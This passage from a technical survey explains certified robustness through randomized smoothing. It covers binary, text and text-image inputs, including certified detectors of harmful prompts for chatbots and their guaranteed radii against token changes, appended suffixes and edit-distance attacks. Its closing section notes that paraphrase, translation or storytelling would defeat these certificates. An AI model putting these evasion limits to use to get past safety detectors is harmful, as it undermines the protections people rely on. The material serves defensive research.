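### Gradients and Lipschitz bounds

Knowing how quickly the vote share changes near x can also increase the certified radius. For Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and p = 0.9, the flat-cut classifier's vote share initially falls by 0.175 per unit of distance, the steepest slope possible at that vote share. If the measured gradient is smaller, f is not the flat-cut classifier, so the certified radius can be larger than 1.28.

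The gradient is hard to estimate because it has one component per coordinate. For an ImageNet picture, a plain average over 100,000 noisy copies has an error of about 1.2, several times the largest possible gradient. Apart from the gradient, Li and colleagues knew of no extra information that earlier work had used to tighten L2 and L∞ certificates without assuming a particular model structure. They call the practical improvement relatively marginal and note that it takes many samples.

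For binary data, the effect of flipping one bit plays the same role, and the existing votes measure it. Suppose the class has 86% of the votes among copies that keep a given bit and 81% among those that flip it. With α = 0.8, the vote share is 0.85 at x and 0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.82 after the adversary flips that bit. Estimating this effect for all 1,024 bits of a fingerprint could certify r = 1 for many predictions that the vote share alone cannot certify. Certifying r = 3 this way would require checking 178 million sets of three bits.

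Suppose f gives a score between 0 and 1 and has a Lipschitz bound L, meaning that the score moves by at most L when one bit changes. We can draw the noisy copies of x and x′ together so that they differ at each altered bit with probability α − β and agree everywhere else. The average score then falls by at most (α − β)Lr when r bits change. With α = 0.8, L = 0.1 and an average score of 0.85, the average stays above one half for up to five changed bits, whereas the agnostic certificate covers none.

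This bound is useless for a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, because L is 1 if flipping a single bit can ever change the answer. For a network with graded scores, using the bound requires proving that L holds on every noisy copy, which means analysing the network's internals. Chen and colleagues suggest Lipschitz constraints as future work but do not use them in their certificates.

### What each assumption costs and returns

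The table starts with the assumptions that are easiest to check.

| Knowledge about f | Cost of checking it | What it returns | Use with L0 or discrete noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never answers at random | Almost none | Very little on long inputs | Formulated by Chen and colleagues, but not used in their experiments |
| It is a known tree or stump ensemble | None, but it restricts the choice of model | The exact vote share and, for some models, the exact worst alteration | Tested on molecules and categorical data |
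| Its vote share under a second noise | Another round of sampling | Larger radii when mistakes occur mostly under heavy noise | Developed for continuous noise |
| Its gradient under noise | Many more samples | Small gains for L2 and L∞ | Developed for continuous noise |
| A Lipschitz bound on its score | A proof about the network | Depends on how small the bound is | Proposed by Chen and colleagues |

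For a network that classifies discrete data, the second vote share looks like the best next step, since it requires only more runs of the same network. If the second noise depends only on the total number of flips, the worst-case problem needs one region for each combination of the number of flips among the altered bits and the number elsewhere. For five altered bits in a 1,024-bit fingerprint, that is 6 × 1,020 = 6,120 regions, which would be manageable to compute.

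## Text tokens and inputs that mix text with images

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each position is a coordinate, an L0 adversary of radius r can replace up to r tokens, and the certificates for replacement noise and masking apply unchanged. Chen and colleagues use these certificates for detectors that decide whether a prompt is harmful before a chatbot answers it. Their vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each token has 50,256 possible replacements.

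### Choosing a threshold

The base classifier f labels each noisy copy of a prompt as harmful or safe. The prompt's score is the share of copies labelled harmful, and the smoothed detector flags the prompt if the score reaches a threshold τ. With τ = 0.5, this is a majority vote. With a lower τ, an adversary must reduce a harmful prompt's score further to evade the detector.

If the noise masks each token independently with probability m, the ablation bound guarantees a prompt with score p at least p − (1 − mʳ) after r changed tokens. This stays at or above τ for every r up to

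⌊ ln(1 − p + τ) / ln m ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With m = 0.9 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 6 at τ = 0.5 and 20 at τ = 0.1. After twenty changes the guaranteed score is only 0.11, which would lose a majority vote but still reaches the lower threshold.

A low threshold causes more false alarms. A harmless question about killing a frozen computer program may look violent when the noise hides "computer program". If f labels 15% of the copies harmful, the detector lets the question through at τ = 0.5 but blocks it at τ = 0.1. The low threshold also leaves harmless prompts without a guarantee, because one changed token could raise a score from 0 to 0.1 and trigger the alarm.

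A vote share of 0.99 is also unrealistic when the noise hides nine tokens in ten. Chen and colleagues measured an average radius of 0.12 tokens at m = 0.9 and 1.82 at m = 0.1 on short harmful requests, using Meta's Llama-3-8B as the detector and a much lower threshold.

### Certificates for short harmful requests

In the main experiments, f has two stages. First, a language model trained to restore corrupted text repairs the noisy copy. Then a chatbot, instructed to treat unclear requests as safe, answers "Safe" or "Unsafe". The certificate covers both stages together, as it did for repaired graphs.

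The test used 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. It used a million noisy copies of each request and a 99% confidence level. One version of the noise masked each token with probability 0.1, and another replaced each token with the same probability. A third version replaced characters instead of tokens, so its radius counts characters.

| Detector | Replaced tokens | Masked tokens | Replaced characters |
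|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |

These are average certified radii at τ = 0.000046. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold by running the detector on 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a harmless set. If f labels none of the copies harmful, the prompt's true score is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. Because they used these same prompts to set the threshold, the result doesn't show how often the detector would flag new harmless prompts.

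Such a detector would require a lot of computation. A prompt with a score of exactly τ produces, on average, one harmful label in about 22,000 copies. To catch such a prompt with 99% probability, the detector would have to examine 100,000 copies of every prompt and flag the prompt if even one copy was labeled harmful.

Higher thresholds are easier to apply but quickly eliminate the certificates. The next table gives the scores that masking requires at m = 0.1, and the average radius over the same 50 requests for three of the detectors.

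| Threshold τ | Required score, 1 token | Required score, 2 tokens | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 0.90005 | 0.99005 | 1.64 |
| 0.001 | 0.901 | 0.991 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 1 | Impossible | 0 |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | 0 |

Sampling can never confirm a score of exactly 1, so with a majority vote none of the requests is certified against even one changed token.

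### How large a radius could be

Changing a few key words can make a harmful request harmless, and a good detector should then stop flagging it. For each request, Chen and colleagues marked the smallest set of tokens whose removal would make it harmless. These sets contained 3.12 tokens on average, so a detector that always judged the meaning correctly could have an average radius of at most 2.12. The certified radius of 2.02 for GPT-4o is close to this limit, but the limit depends on the authors' own annotations.

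Masking has the same limit. If the harmful meaning depends on K tokens, the noise masks all of them with probability mᴷ. A detector that needs at least one of them can therefore score at most 1 − mᴷ. Certifying K changes requires a score of 1 − mᴷ + τ, which is always slightly higher.

A detector that guesses missing words can exceed the limit. When GPT-4o repaired the masked copies for the Llama-3-8B detector, the average radius rose from 1.82 to 2.76. GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful request from context even after the noise hides the words that made it harmful. The larger radius may therefore include altered prompts that the detector still flags even though they are no longer harmful.

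Longer prompts contain more evidence, but the gain is limited. Repeating each request five times raised the annotated limit to 14.6 tokens and the average radius for masking with m = 0.25 from 1.44 to 6.84. At this threshold, the formula allows a radius of at most 7, even for a perfect score.

### Changes confined to the end of a prompt

Many attacks leave the harmful request intact and append a string to it. To model this, Chen and colleagues added 20 copies of a padding string to the end of each request, then applied noise with probability 0.25 to everything after the first ten tokens. For Llama-3-8B, the average radius was 6.41 tokens when the noise replaced tokens and 6.57 when it masked them.

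The adversary in this test can replace tokens only in the noisy region, which has a fixed length. The 6.41 is therefore a number of replacements, not the length of a string that an attacker may add.

More noise gives larger radii. At a probability of 0.5, the average radius is 11.47 for replacement and 12.35 for masking. If masking hides everything after the first ten tokens, the radius is infinite because the detector's output doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt. But a few words added after the tenth token, such as "do not answer this", can make a request harmless, and they wouldn't change this detector's output.

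### Changing text and an image together

A caption and a picture can each be harmless alone but offensive together. Delattre, Wu and colleagues certify detectors for such inputs in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They randomly replace or mask tokens and independently add Gaussian noise to the image. The adversary may change r tokens and move the image by an L2 distance of up to D.

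Separate certificates for the text and the image don't guarantee robustness to changes to both at once. Suppose the text is a single bit, which the noise keeps with probability 0.8, and the vote share is 0.9. The guaranteed share is 0.60 if an attacker flips the bit, and 0.61 if the attacker instead moves the image by D = σ. A majority vote therefore withstands either change alone, but both together can reduce the share to 0.32.

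Each separate certificate accounts for a worst-case classifier that uses only one part of the input. A joint certificate must also account for classifiers that use both parts, such as one that returns the class on a flipped bit only when the image noise points away from the altered image.

Applying the certificates in sequence gives a valid but loose bound. The flipped bit leaves at least 0.60, which the Gaussian formula then reduces to 0.23. The exact value is 0.32, so some predictions would lose their certificates unnecessarily.

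The exact calculation starts with the regions of text copies, which have clean masses Pᵢ, altered masses Qᵢ and likelihood ratios ηᵢ. Let s be the distance, in units of σ, by which the noisy image lies from the clean image in the direction of the adversary's change. The worst classifier returns the class when

s ≤ c + (σ/D) ln ηᵢ.

The only unknown is the number c, which must give the observed vote share at the clean input:

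P₁Φ(c + (σ/D) ln η₁) + … + PₙΦ(c + (σ/D) ln ηₙ) = p.

The guaranteed share at the altered input is then

Q₁Φ(c + (σ/D) ln η₁ − D/σ) + … + QₙΦ(c + (σ/D) ln ηₙ − D/σ).

The text thus determines where the worst classifier divides the noisy images. In the example, c is 1.41. This classifier returns the class for s up to 2.80 if the bit is unchanged, and for s up to 0.03 if it has flipped. The guaranteed share is 0.2 × Φ(1.80) + 0.8 × Φ(−0.97) = 0.32.

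The left side of the equation for p increases with c, so bisection can find c. All changes to r tokens are equivalent under the text noise, and the worst image change uses the full distance D, so each pair of budgets needs only one such calculation.

The image noise also removes the ties that can make the worst classifier for discrete noise answer at random, because it spreads the copies in each text region over a continuous range of ratios. A yes-or-no rule can then match any vote share. As D approaches zero, the ties return and the calculation becomes the region-by-region filling of Lemma 2.

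Masking is a partial exception, because a copy that shows one of the original tokens the adversary replaced has an infinite ratio regardless of the image. Such copies have a total probability of 1 − mʳ. If p is no larger than this, the guarantee is zero. Otherwise it is

mʳ Φ( Φ⁻¹( (p − 1 + mʳ)/mʳ ) − D/σ ).

### Tests on census records and memes

Delattre and colleagues first tested the method on the Adult census data with a linear classifier. With no category changed, certified accuracy stayed above 30% up to an L2 radius of 1.9, measured in standard deviations of the numerical features. With two categories changed, no certificate extended beyond a radius of 0.75. Unlike the joint certificate for stumps, this method works with any base classifier.

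The main test used LLaVA-Guard, a model that judges whether images and text are safe. Delattre and colleagues selected 400 image-text pairs from the Hateful Memes collection, choosing pairs that the model considered unsafe only in combination. The adversary could append tokens to the caption and alter the image. The noise replaced tokens in the appended region with probability 0.25. The certificates used 10,000 noisy copies and 99% confidence.

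| Certificate | Average image radius | Average number of appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint image radius of 3.76 assumes one appended token. The averages cover only about 100 pairs, chosen because at least one method could certify them. Against three appended tokens and an image change of 0.5, the joint method certified 38% of examples with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1. It certified almost no examples against five or more tokens.

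If the adversary can change tokens anywhere in the caption, the average text radius falls to 0.33, compared with 1.02 for the text-only certificate. One word often decides whether a meme is offensive, and noise throughout the caption can destroy that word.

These results again use τ = 0.000046, which Chen and colleagues calibrated for different detectors on text alone. Delattre and colleagues call this threshold conservative. It reduces the risk of missing harmful inputs, but it also makes certification easier. At σ = 1, a majority vote could certify an image radius of at most 3.31, even if all 10,000 copies received the same label.

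Raising the replacement probability from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the average number of certified tokens from 2.29 to 4.00, but reduced the share of examples with a certificate from 82% to 59%. All the shares in this comparison are multiples of 1/17, which suggests a very small sample. In a broader safety benchmark of 1,680 examples, just 7.5% were unsafe only when the text and image were combined. Their average radii were similar, at 3.62 tokens and an image distance of 3.37.

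Delattre and colleagues also tried hiding random parts of both inputs, as the earlier method MMCert does. Keeping half the tokens and half the image patches reduced the average unsafe score from 1.00 to 0.12, because many copies lost a word or part of the picture that was essential to the joint meaning. The paper reports that none of 100 examples exceeded the threshold. This threshold cannot be τ = 0.000046, since an average of 0.12 requires some scores far above that, so MMCert must have been tested more strictly than the joint method.

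### Insertions and deletions

L0 distance compares inputs position by position. Inserting one word at the start of a sentence shifts every other word, so this single edit may change almost every position. It also changes the sentence's length, and L0 distance is only defined for inputs of equal length. Padding every text to a fixed length handles words added at the end but not words inserted earlier.

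Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Smoothing can certify robustness in edit distance with noise that deletes each token with probability m and joins the remaining tokens.

The inputs x and x′ can produce exactly the same shortened texts if the noise deletes every token outside their longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both. After r replacements, r tokens of each input lie outside this subsequence, and the noise deletes all r with probability mʳ, so the guarantee is the same as for masking. After r insertions, the common subsequence is x itself, and x′ can produce the same shortened texts as x once the noise deletes the r new tokens.

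| Type of edit | Guaranteed share after r edits | Certified radius for m = 0.9, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | p − (1 − mʳ) | 6 |
| Insertion | mʳp | 6 |
| Deletion | 1 − (1 − p)/mʳ | 37 |

The radii are for a majority vote. Replacements are the most damaging kind of edit, so the certificate also covers any mixture of six edits. Masking would give the same radius for replacements alone but, unlike deletion, it shows the base classifier where tokens are missing.

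Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and remain recognisable, so a single deletion rate does not suit all texts equally well. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the rate depend on length. For a text of n tokens, the rate is 1 − k/n, subject to a minimum, so the noise keeps about k tokens of a long text on average. With k = 20, the rate is 80% for a 100-token text and 98% for a 1,000-token text.

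This complicates the proof because inserting or deleting a token changes the deletion rate. The likelihood of a shortened text under the two inputs then depends on how many tokens remain. Huang and colleagues group the possible deletions by this number and fill the groups in order, much as in Lemma 2. They check every way of dividing r edits among the three types. Their bound is valid but not necessarily tight. An extended version, AdaptDel+, uses training data to choose the best k for each range of text lengths.

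They tested both versions on two sets of reviews, a spam collection, and a set of reliable and unreliable news articles, with the language model RoBERTa as the base classifier. Compared with earlier certificates based on masking or a fixed deletion rate, the average certified radius rose by more than 50%, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The gains were largest for long texts.

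The median number of altered texts that a certificate covers rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to about five more edits. With 50,000 possible tokens and a text a few hundred tokens long, allowing one more edit multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly a million.

### When an attacker rewrites the prompt

An attacker can paraphrase a harmful request, translate it or hide it in a long story. This may change nearly every token while preserving the meaning, so a radius of two or even twenty tokens offers no protection. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a syntactic substitute for similarity in meaning. Chen and colleagues exclude attacks with very long prompts from their guarantees, and their main certificates cover only the detector's classification, not a chatbot's reply.

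Even a small radius rules out the smallest edits. With masking at m = 0.1 and τ = 0.000046, a request with a score above 0.99005 stays flagged after any change to one or two tokens. Swapping or misspelling one or two words in that request can therefore work only if it changes at least three tokens.

The defender learns much less from a prompt that passes the detector, because it might be a harmful request with two tokens changed. To rule this out, the defender would have to show that every prompt within two token changes also scores below τ, but under this noise a single change can raise a score by up to 0.9. The defender can conclude only that no prompt within two changes scores above 0.99005, so a harmful request that scores 0.95 could still be within two changes.
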